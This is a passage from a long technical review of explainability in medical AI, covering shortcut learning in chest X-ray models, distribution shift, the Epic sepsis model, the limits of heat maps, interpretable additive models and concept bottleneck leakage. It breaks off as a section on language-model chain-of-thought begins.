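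But twelve of the fourteen also tied their trust to how well the tool agreed with their own thinking, and a neonatal specialist preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". The radiology review warns against this habit. It is harmless when the prediction is correct, as it was in both scenarios. Rahman and colleagues chose correct alerts to see whether imperfect explanations would lead clinicians to dismiss them, so no participant had to decide what to do about a false alarm that came with one convincing explanation and one strange one.

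## Shortcuts and changes of hospital, scanner or patient group

An explanation can describe a model accurately without showing that the model will fail at another hospital. The model may have learned a shortcut, or it may be sound but perform poorly under distribution shift.

### How a model learns a shortcut

Suppose a developer pools equal numbers of chest X-rays from two hospitals. Pneumonia appears in 34% of the films from one and 1% of the films from the other. Training adjusts a neural network to reduce its loss, which for a yes-or-no diagnosis is usually the cross-entropy:

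$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

Here *yᵢ* is 1 if film *i* shows pneumonia and 0 if it does not, and *pᵢ* is the predicted probability. A network that gives every film the overall rate of 17.5% has a loss of 0.46. A network that identifies the hospital and gives each film that hospital's rate has a loss of 0.35, about a quarter lower, without using any information from the lungs. An equal reduction from detecting pneumonia would count the same in the formula, and a lettered marker in the corner of a film may be much easier to learn than a faint shadow.

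Developers usually test a network on films they set aside at random from the same collection. These films come from the same two hospitals with the same disease rates, so the shortcut works on them too and raises the test score. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

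Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this pattern in 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays pooled from the two. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone, 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone and 0.815 on Indiana X-rays. A rule that ignored the images and ranked X-rays only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled X-rays.

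Another network correctly identified the hospital for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right helped, but they were not necessary. When Zech and colleagues divided each NIH film into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per film were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Using films from only one hospital would not have solved the problem. A network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency films without error in 6,254 films, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients.

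To isolate the effect of disease rates, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC on new films from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
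| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network that scored worst in internal testing scored best on the Indiana films. Those films included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each figure in the last column could be off by almost 0.1, but the largest gaps between internal and external results are too big to be due to chance.

### What changes between hospitals

A model that uses no shortcuts can also perform worse at a new hospital, on a new scanner or in a new patient group, and what goes wrong depends on the kind of change. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk, which the AUC measures. Calibration is how well its predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the disease.

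A change in the disease rate alone leaves discrimination intact but spoils calibration. If π is the disease rate, and a film is LR times as likely to come from a patient with pneumonia as from one without, the correct risk *p* follows from

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=LR\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

A film with a likelihood ratio of 4 should get a risk of 68% at Mount Sinai's disease rate and 5% at NIH's. The films' ranking by risk stays the same, and anyone who knows the new disease rate can correct the risks with this formula. Without the correction, alarms become much less useful. Zech and colleagues set the Mount Sinai network to catch 95% of cases at each site. At Mount Sinai, 48% of its alarms were correct, compared with 1.4% at NIH. The lower disease rate alone would have reduced this share to about 2%.

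Conversely, a change in the patients can lower a model's AUC without harming its calibration. If a model has learned correctly how age and blood pressure relate to risk, its predicted risks may stay accurate in a geriatric ward, but its AUC will probably fall because the patients resemble each other more and are harder to rank. Calibration also worsens if the ward contains kinds of patients that were rare in the training data.

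Changes in measurement have more varied effects. A laboratory analyser that reads every lactate slightly high raises everyone's predicted risk but hardly changes how patients rank. If only some of the hospital's analysers read high, the ranking becomes less accurate too. Scanners differ in more complicated ways. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres, in which moving a model between manufacturers or scanning protocols lowered its AUC by an average of 0.05.

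Changes in clinical practice are the hardest to repair because they alter what an input indicates about the patient. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung treated with a chest tube. Many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax already show the tube, so a network may learn to detect tubes. It could then work at every hospital that tests it on treated patients but fail on untreated patients in an emergency department. Recalibration cannot help because it changes the predicted risks but not how the network ranks patients.

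Moving a model to a new hospital usually combines several of these changes. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH films and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One, a convolutional network, still ranked Stanford's films well for pulmonary oedema, with an AUC above 0.82. But at the alarm threshold chosen at NIH, it detected under 1% of Stanford's cases, compared with 42% at NIH. In Hanoi, both networks' average AUC rose, probably because five radiologists had agreed on the labels there, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

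### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of this kind in ordinary hospital use involved a sepsis model, which did not use images. Epic Systems, whose electronic record system more than half of US hospitals used at the time, released the model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

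In 2021, Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations in Michigan, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. They excluded scores that came after a clinician had already intervened, and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic disputed the study. Tests elsewhere gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

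Singh traced the discrepancy to the training label. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had timed its onset by the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors noticed sepsis. It also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted.

An explanation might have exposed part of this. The first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, so a list of the largest terms would have been an exact account of each score. If antibiotics had ranked high for many patients, an auditor would have had good reason to suspect that the model was relying on the doctors' decisions. But no such list could have revealed the use of billing codes in the labels or the AUC of 0.63. Finding those required knowing how Epic made the labels and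 comparing the scores with what happened to the patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, uses the Sepsis-3 definition as its label, and can be trained further on each hospital's own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 in Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, while the old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the same systems. All four had trained the new version locally, so the study cannot separate the effect of local training from the effects of the new label and model type.

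Local training did not make scores comparable between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alarm threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Michigan would catch fewer cases if it used Emory's threshold. Even with each hospital's own threshold, between 74% and 87% of the patients who triggered an alert did not develop sepsis. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and how soon the blood count is ready depends on the hospital's staffing and laboratory. In Michigan, Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases for this reason.

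These figures may still slightly overstate performance, because the Sepsis-3 label requires orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to place them. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change after the new version was introduced. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

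### When a heat map reveals a shortcut

Heat maps have exposed some shortcuts. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a network the same way. Its 408 positive X-rays came from published figures and websites, and its 112,120 negative ones came from NIH. Any systematic difference between the two collections, such as cropping or lettering, therefore also distinguished positive images from negative ones. The network lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

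The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted left and right markers, arrows that authors had drawn on the published figures, the image borders and the patients' shoulders. To test whether such features mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell about 280-fold for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one, far more than would be expected from random swaps.

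This is strong evidence, mostly because of the swap. The maps suggested what to test, but DeGrave and colleagues had reason to look for a shortcut before drawing any maps, because they knew how the data had been assembled and had already seen the network fail in Spain.

There is a good case that testing a network at another hospital is not enough by itself to rule out shortcuts. A network can tell a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, almost as well at a new hospital as at the old one. If COVID-19 is more common among men at both hospitals, the network can gain accuracy at both by recognising men. It would then do well on the external test despite using a shortcut, which an explanation might reveal.

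In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined that condition by deliberately building shortcuts into networks. One task was to estimate bone age category from hand X-rays. They trained a network with a hospital tag on the images of pre-pubertal children until adding the tag to other images changed its answer to "pre-puberty" at least 85% of the time. They also used striped patterns and a blurred background as shortcuts, and trained comparison networks that ignored all three.

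Four heat-map methods highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the network relied on it. The similarity between these maps and a map of the tag alone was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps of networks that ignored the tag scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an auditor could easily conclude that a sound network relied on the tag. When the image contained no tag, the maps gave no clear sign that the network was defective. For the blurred background, all four methods worked poorly even when Adebayo and colleagues knew what to look for.

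They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds. Without an explanation, the median rating for a defective network was 4. With heat maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been told about possible shortcuts, so the heat maps made people somewhat more cautious but not enough to reject the network. The only median below 3 came from informed participants who used a method that measures how strongly the network responds to a concept the user names in advance, such as "hospital tag".

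The test without tags is rather severe, since an auditor who looks at hundreds of real films would probably see some with the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure for the same problem and argues that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Still, the known successes fit the pattern that Adebayo and colleagues describe. The hospital markers were visible and separate from the lungs, and the researchers already had reason to be suspicious. Zech and colleagues noticed from looking through the images themselves that Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its films with black and white inverted.

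### Shortcuts in the same place as the disease

A heat map shows only where a network found its evidence, so two very different networks can produce similar maps. Suppose one network detects pneumonia from white patches in the lung. Another predicts pneumonia from the sharpness of the film, because films from the hospital with more pneumonia are sharper, and it estimates sharpness from the fine blood vessels in the lung. Both maps highlight the lung, so a radiologist would approve of both. The second map would be faithful to the network but would not reveal that it relies on sharpness.

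This is a limit on what a map can show, so drawing the map more accurately would not remove it. It applies to any shortcut that lies in the image of the tissue itself, including contrast, noise, texture and the effects of image compression. Such a map is worse than an uninformative explanation, because a highlighted lung looks like evidence that the network uses the right signs.

Such shortcuts exist in real data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one kind of shortcut in a dataset. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 films from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open collection that computer scientists assembled, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

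The method examines the data and needs no explanation of the diagnostic network. An auditor with access to that network can also change the suspected property, for example by blurring the sharper hospital's films to match the others, and check whether the predictions change. *RoentMod* (2025) uses synthetic changes to chest X-rays in this way to identify and correct shortcuts. With either approach, someone must first suspect that sharpness matters. Collecting more films does not necessarily help, as *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out. If the new films come from the same two hospitals, they carry the same difference.

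### Heat maps as a warning at a new hospital

Even if heat maps miss many shortcuts, they might still warn a doctor that a particular prediction is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this across their three sites, with 303,768 predictions from each network. One was the convolutional network and the other a vision transformer, which compares patches across the whole image. For every positive prediction, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest:

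$$E=\frac{\text{share of the map's total heat inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

Evenly spread heat gives an *E* of 1. If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heat, *E* is 1.6, which was typical of the convolutional network. If doctors can spot errors by noticing that the heat is in the wrong place, wrong predictions should tend to have a lower *E* than correct ones.

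For the convolutional network, a correct positive prediction had a higher *E* than a wrong one about 48% of the time at NIH and 49% at Stanford, which is no better than chance. In Hanoi the figure was 62%. A much simpler signal, how far the network's output lay above the alarm threshold, was higher for the correct prediction 65% of the time at NIH, 61% at Stanford and 69% in Hanoi.

Combining the two signals did not help either. At NIH, predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so a warning system tuned there treated concentrated maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such predictions were less likely to be wrong, and adding the maps made the system worse. Of the convolutional network's positive predictions in Hanoi, 57% were false. Keeping only the half furthest above the threshold reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps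 reduced it to 50%.

One reason is mathematical. The convolutional network averages each learned pattern *Aᵏ* over all *Z* positions, multiplies the averages by fixed weights *wₖ* and adds a constant *b*:

$$y=b+\sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=b+\sum_{i,j}\Bigl(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the Grad-CAM map before the step that removes negative values. This map is therefore the network's output spread over the image, and its values add up to the output minus a constant. Because the map restates the network's output, it does not give a doctor an independent second opinion, however convincing it looks.

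*E* is a coarse measure. It would not change if a map highlighted the left lung when the abnormality was in the right one, an error a radiologist might notice. Both networks are also standard designs, so the result may not hold for larger models with broader training. But the result comes from real moves between hospitals, and the maps were also less reliable at showing finer locations. In 58% of cases at Stanford, the brightest point of the convolutional network's map fell inside the abnormality that radiologists had outlined. When other radiologists marked a single point, it fell inside the outline in 89% of cases.

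### Unequal results for groups of patients

Even within a single hospital, a model can work less well for some patients than for others, and its average performance can easily hide this. For example, if one group accounts for 90% of cases, a model that catches 85% of the cases in that group and 55% of the rest catches 82% overall.

Wong and colleagues checked the second Epic model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Its performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but they found no other major differences. This is reassuring about ranking within groups, which is what the AUC measures, but it does not show that a single alarm threshold catches the same share of cases in each group. If one group's scores all ran ten points too low, its AUC would not change, but the hospital would miss more of that group's cases. The thresholds of 14 and 37 show how large such differences can be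 between hospitals.

Explanations can also be less faithful for some groups than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how well simpler models used to explain a black box reproduced its predictions in each group. One of the four datasets contained 21,139 intensive-care patients, with death as the outcome and patients grouped by sex.

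Most gaps in the intensive-care data were small. For example, LIME's agreement with a neural network differed by 1.4 percentage points between the sexes. The largest gap was 8.1 points, in the AUC measuring how well a short decision tree agreed with the logistic regression it imitated. The regression's own AUC differed by only 3.6 points. The study's most striking figure, a shortfall of 21.4 points for the worst-served racial group, comes from data on law students.

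SHAP had no gap when it used every input, because its scores add up to the prediction by definition. This does not show that the individual scores are equally informative for everyone. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to fewer inputs, which is closer to what a doctor sees, because clinical screens usually list only a few.

Unequal faithfulness can also mislead anyone who uses explanations to check a model for bias. Suppose a black box predicts death for 10% of men and 10% of women. A simpler model copies it exactly for men but misses half of the predicted deaths among women, so it predicts death for only 5% of them. An auditor who studied only the simpler model would see a bias that the black box does not have. Similar errors could also hide a real bias. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the distortion equals the difference between the groups' average errors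 in copying the black box. An explanation can therefore be quite inaccurate overall and still show this kind of bias correctly, as long as its average error is the same for both groups.

Balancing the groups when training the simpler model did not consistently narrow the gap between them. In the intensive-care data, it looked promising for the tree that imitated the neural network, but it substantially widened the gap for the tree that imitated the logistic regression. The smallest group did not always get the worst explanations, so a hospital has to measure which patients get poorer ones. Even equal scores might not be enough. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that fairness also requires every group to be equally able to understand an explanation and act on it, which comparing attributions cannot establish.

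## Models built to be readable

An interpretable model's explanation is the calculation itself, so the two always match. Feature scores and heat maps may not match the model's calculation, which is their main weakness. Clinicians must still recognise when an interpretable model is wrong, and even a fully readable formula can rest on disputed values, as formulas for allocating donor livers do.

### Points scores and additive models

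The simplest interpretable models in medicine are points scores. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that physicians have developed hundreds of them. Each finding has a whole number of points, and the total gives the risk:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+\sum_j b_jx_j)}},\qquad b_j\in\{-10,\dots,10\}$$

Here *xⱼ* is 1 if the patient has finding *j* and 0 otherwise, and *bⱼ* is the number of points for that finding. Suppose low blood pressure scores 2, fever scores 1 and *b₀* is −3. A patient with both has a 50% risk, and a patient with only a fever has a 12% risk. Software can choose the points by minimising the prediction error plus a penalty λ for every finding in the score, so that a finding is included only if it reduces the error by more than λ. The computation is hard because the points must be whole numbers. Rudin warns that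 rounding the weights of a logistic regression instead tends to give an inaccurate score.

A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

Each *fⱼ* is a curve that shows how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. The optional second sum covers selected pairs of inputs that act together. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs.

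For example, a model of death from pneumonia might start from −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. If the age curve adds 0.35 for an 86-year-old and the temperature curve adds 1 for a very high fever, the total is −0.85 and the risk is 30%. If the model has no pair terms, the curves also show exactly how the total would change if an input changed. Bringing the fever down to a level where the temperature curve is zero would take 1 off the total. SHAP scores do not generally show this.

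### The pneumonia and asthma case

In the mid-1990s, a large US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

The project also tried a program that learns if-then rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment greatly reduced their risk. But a system that used this rule to decide whom to send home could have denied them that care.

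The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have repaired this, for example by retraining without asthma patients, but they did not know what similar patterns the networks might contain. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment and therefore appear to be at low risk. The project chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct this by changing one visible weight.

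Caruana, Lou and colleagues told this story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) and tried to recover the lost accuracy with an additive model that included terms for pairs of variables. They trained it on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on 4,352 others. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. An expert could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, but the paper does not report using an edited model on patients.

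The curves also revealed problems the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, possibly because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate curve had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero and none had one between 40 and 120. Apparently, whoever prepared the data had entered normal rates as zero.

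This case is a strong argument against relying on testing alone. Reading the model exposed the dangerous term, but ordinary validation would have favored keeping it. The test patients with asthma had received intensive care too, so a model with the term would probably score better on them than a corrected one. Testing at a second hospital would not help if that hospital treated asthma patients the same way.

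For the same reason, these records cannot show whether an edit is right. Setting the asthma term to zero treats asthma as harmless, but Caruana and colleagues say that asthma patients have a much higher risk if they are not hospitalised. The records contain too few asthma patients who were not hospitalised to show how much higher, so the new value has to come from expert judgement.

### Errors that a reader would miss

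The asthma term stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge. The curve shows only that asthma lowers the predicted risk. The reader must already know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and, to work out what went wrong, must also know how hospitals treat these patients.

Doctors reviewing a model could miss a false term that agrees with their expectations. The pneumonia data also recorded whether patients came from a nursing home. Suppose these patients died more often partly because doctors gave them less intensive care. The model would then overstate the danger of their illness, the reverse of the asthma error. Doctors expect nursing home residents to be at higher risk, so they would probably not question the term.

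People can also easily find reasons for patterns that may be accidental. The predicted risk jumps slightly at age 67, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity or health insurance. They add that such details might instead come from overfitting (fitting chance features of the training data) or from correlations with other variables.

Removing a term can also move its effect elsewhere. Caruana and colleagues warn that if someone removes a feature and retrains the model, the curves for correlated features will change. Suppose that in a simple linear model asthma changes the risk score by −0.50 and wheezing by +0.10, and that 40% of wheezing patients have asthma, compared with 5% of the others. Without asthma in the data, the coefficient for wheezing becomes

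$$0.10+(-0.50)\times(0.40-0.05)=-0.075$$

Wheezing now appears slightly protective. The error is smaller and harder to notice, and it affects wheezing patients who do not have asthma. It is therefore safer to keep asthma in the data during training and edit its term afterwards.

A model's size can also make it hard to read. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which an expert could check in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, which predicts readmission to hospital within 30 days and has 4,456 terms. For each of three patients, they showed the six terms that raised the risk most. Each term's number is an exact part of the calculation, but a doctor shown six terms out of thousands sees only a small part of the model. Rudin suggests that people can handle about seven items at once.

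### Rudin's argument and the cost in accuracy

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. Like Babic and colleagues, she objects that a post hoc explanation cannot match the black box perfectly. If it is right for 90% of patients, a doctor can't tell whether the current patient is among the other 10%. When something goes wrong, investigators also have two models to examine instead of one. Finally, a doctor often has information that the model lacks, and can adjust a risk estimate sensibly only if the doctor can see what it already includes.

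The usual objection is that interpretable models are less accurate, which Rudin calls a myth, at least as a general rule. Both of Caruana and colleagues' tasks, which use structured data, support her:

| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
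| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive models match or beat the black boxes, while logistic regression does worst on both tasks. On the other pneumonia dataset, logistic regression trailed the neural networks by 0.09. The loss in accuracy therefore depends heavily on which interpretable model a developer tries, and a comparison that includes only logistic regression may exaggerate it. But the table includes no modern neural network, and neither task involves raw images.

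Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist in many fields. When data are limited, many different models usually have nearly the same accuracy, and she calls this group of models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple, accurate model. The argument is probabilistic, so it does not guarantee one for any particular disease.

One philosophical objection to preferring simple models is that nature need not be simple. Rudin avoids this objection because she claims only that a simple model can fit the data, not that it is true. But equally accurate models can rely on different features, as in the example of C-reactive protein and procalcitonin. Rudin welcomes the choice because experts can pick a model they find interpretable. However, they may pick the one that agrees with what they already believe, and its readability would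 then make a questionable belief look like a finding.

*The Allure of Simplicity* offers a more practical standard, treating opacity as a problem to the extent that it prevents people from ensuring that a model works in other settings or from combining it well with a clinician's judgement. By that standard, interpretable design is the most promising available strategy, but simplicity has no value in itself.

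Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require developers to report how well interpretable models performed on the same task. The weaker rule seems more workable because a regulator would not have to prove that a suitable model exists. It would also show how often choosing an interpretable model means losing accuracy.

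### Concept bottleneck models

Points and curves do not work for raw images, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. A concept bottleneck model handles this by dividing the task in two. One part, *g*, turns the image *x* into scores for named findings, and a second part, *f*, uses only those scores to make the diagnosis:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) applied a concept bottleneck model to 36,369 knee X-rays. The model first scored ten findings, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then graded the arthritis on a four-level scale from those scores. Developers can train the two parts separately or jointly. In joint training, the loss is the error in the grade plus λ times the error in the findings, so if λ is small, the scores may stop matching the findings they are named for when that makes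 the grade more accurate.

The typical error was 0.418 of a grade for the joint model and 0.441 for an ordinary network. Readability did not reduce accuracy here, but the task suited a readable model because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade. On photographs of 200 bird species, the concept models misidentified between 20% and 24% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

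Later medical results are mixed. In *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (2024), a standard concept bottleneck model classified 85.9% of skin lesions correctly and a new version 88.2%, compared with 86.5% for an ordinary network. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Another concept-based method reached only 75.8%. In *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (2026), models used radiologists' concepts plus nodule size to predict whether lung nodules were malignant. They were about as accurate as nodule size alone, so the concepts made the predictions easier to read but hardly more accurate.

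The part that turns the image into findings is still a black box. It can use a shortcut to detect a bone spur just as an ordinary network can use one to detect arthritis. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested concept models on images of birds and everyday objects, and found that a model can get both its concepts and its predictions right while relying on the wrong part of the image.

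### How concept scores leak information

Concept leakage occurs when the score for a finding carries information beyond the finding, and the diagnosis layer uses that extra information. Suppose a network gives a bone spur score of 0.91 to films from a clinic with mild cases and 0.93 to films from a hospital with severe ones. A radiologist sees "bone spur: yes" both times, but the diagnosis layer can use the difference in scores to distinguish the clinic's patients from the hospital's.

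Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The correct answer to both concepts was now always "no", so a model that used only the concepts should have been right 50% of the time, but the actual model was right 69% of the time. The concept scores were probabilities that varied with the shape of each digit, and the second network had learned to use this variation.

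The concept network in this experiment had never been trained on the odd-or-even task, so separate training does not prevent leakage. In a second experiment, the label depended on three independent facts, but the model had concepts for only two. Perfect knowledge of those two would give an AUC of 0.875, yet the model reached 0.999. The scores named after those two facts also carried the third, and a doctor reading them would have had no sign of it.

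One remedy for leakage is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) says this rules out leakage by definition. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about the data. A wrong "yes" can also be informative if the network makes that mistake mainly on films of very sick patients. In Alshami and colleagues' tests, yes-or-no concepts leaked less but often made the model less accurate.

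Researchers can measure leakage by comparing how much the predicted concept *cᵢ* and the true concept *cᵢ\** reveal about the diagnosis *y*:

$$\text{leakage}_i=\max\Bigl(0,\ \frac{I(c_i;y)-I(c_i^*;y)}{H(y)}\Bigr)$$

*I* is the information that the concept and the diagnosis share, and *H(y)* is the total uncertainty about the diagnosis. A low value alone does not show that a model is sound. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052. Another design scored only 0.002, but it made its predictions from the image instead of its concepts.

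*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that some leakage is benign. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage misses useful evidence. Such a model may be less accurate, and correcting its concepts may help less. The paper also objects that critics call leaky models uninterpretable without defining interpretability in a measurable way.

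This is a good defence of leaky models as predictors but a weaker one of their explanations, because a radiologist who agrees with all ten findings still can't conclude that those findings account for the diagnosis. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make shortcuts easier to learn, but regards this as a general problem of neural networks.

Adding concepts can make a model less prone to leakage, but the new concepts must also help explain the diagnosis. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) studied acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, in 1,953 intensive-care patients. They used a language model to extract additional concepts from clinical notes, which improved performance by 8% to 10%. They argue that the notes are less prone to leakage because the people who wrote them did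 not label the patients. However, the clinician who assigned the labels had read the notes, and one of the new concepts, whether the discharge summary suggested the syndrome, comes close to restating the diagnosis.

### Whether people can correct the model

The main practical attraction of a concept bottleneck is that a doctor can overrule a finding and see the diagnosis change. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) simulated this by replacing every wrong concept with the right one. The AUC rose by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for breast calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. These gains are a best case, because the wrong concepts were already known in the simulation.

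Correcting only some of a model's errors can make a diagnosis worse. Suppose a model misses the irregular margin of a breast cancer but wrongly reports a shadow behind it, and the two errors cancel out. A radiologist who notices and removes only the false shadow will lower the predicted risk of a real cancer.

Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, measured such effects on three collections of breast ultrasound images. They separated the average harm *H* that corrections caused from the average benefit *G*:

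$$\text{error after}=\text{error before}+H-G$$

One study compared models trained to perform well on average across possible corrections with models trained for the worst case. Both started from the same uncorrected predictions. In all 21 comparisons, worst-case training reduced the harm from corrections but reduced the benefit even more. The models were safer to correct mainly because they responded less to corrections. Reporting only the reduction in harm would therefore have made the less helpful model look better.

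Both studies used concepts known to be correct, so neither tested whether a radiologist would notice the errors. This gap is serious because Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that wrong advice from AI misled even physicians trained to use it. A named finding gives a radiologist something definite to check against the image, which a heat map often does not, but she still has to check it and disagree with the model when it is wrong.

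## Written reasoning from language models

A language model that suggests a diagnosis usually gives its reasons in fluent sentences, which are far easier to read than a heat map or a list of concept scores. Researchers call step-by-step reasoning of this kind a chain of thought, and many developers treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 1,000 recent papers on the technique with the help of a language model. Of the 35 on medical AI, 14 made central claims that hold only if the written reasoning reflects the model's computation.

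### Why the text can differ from the computation

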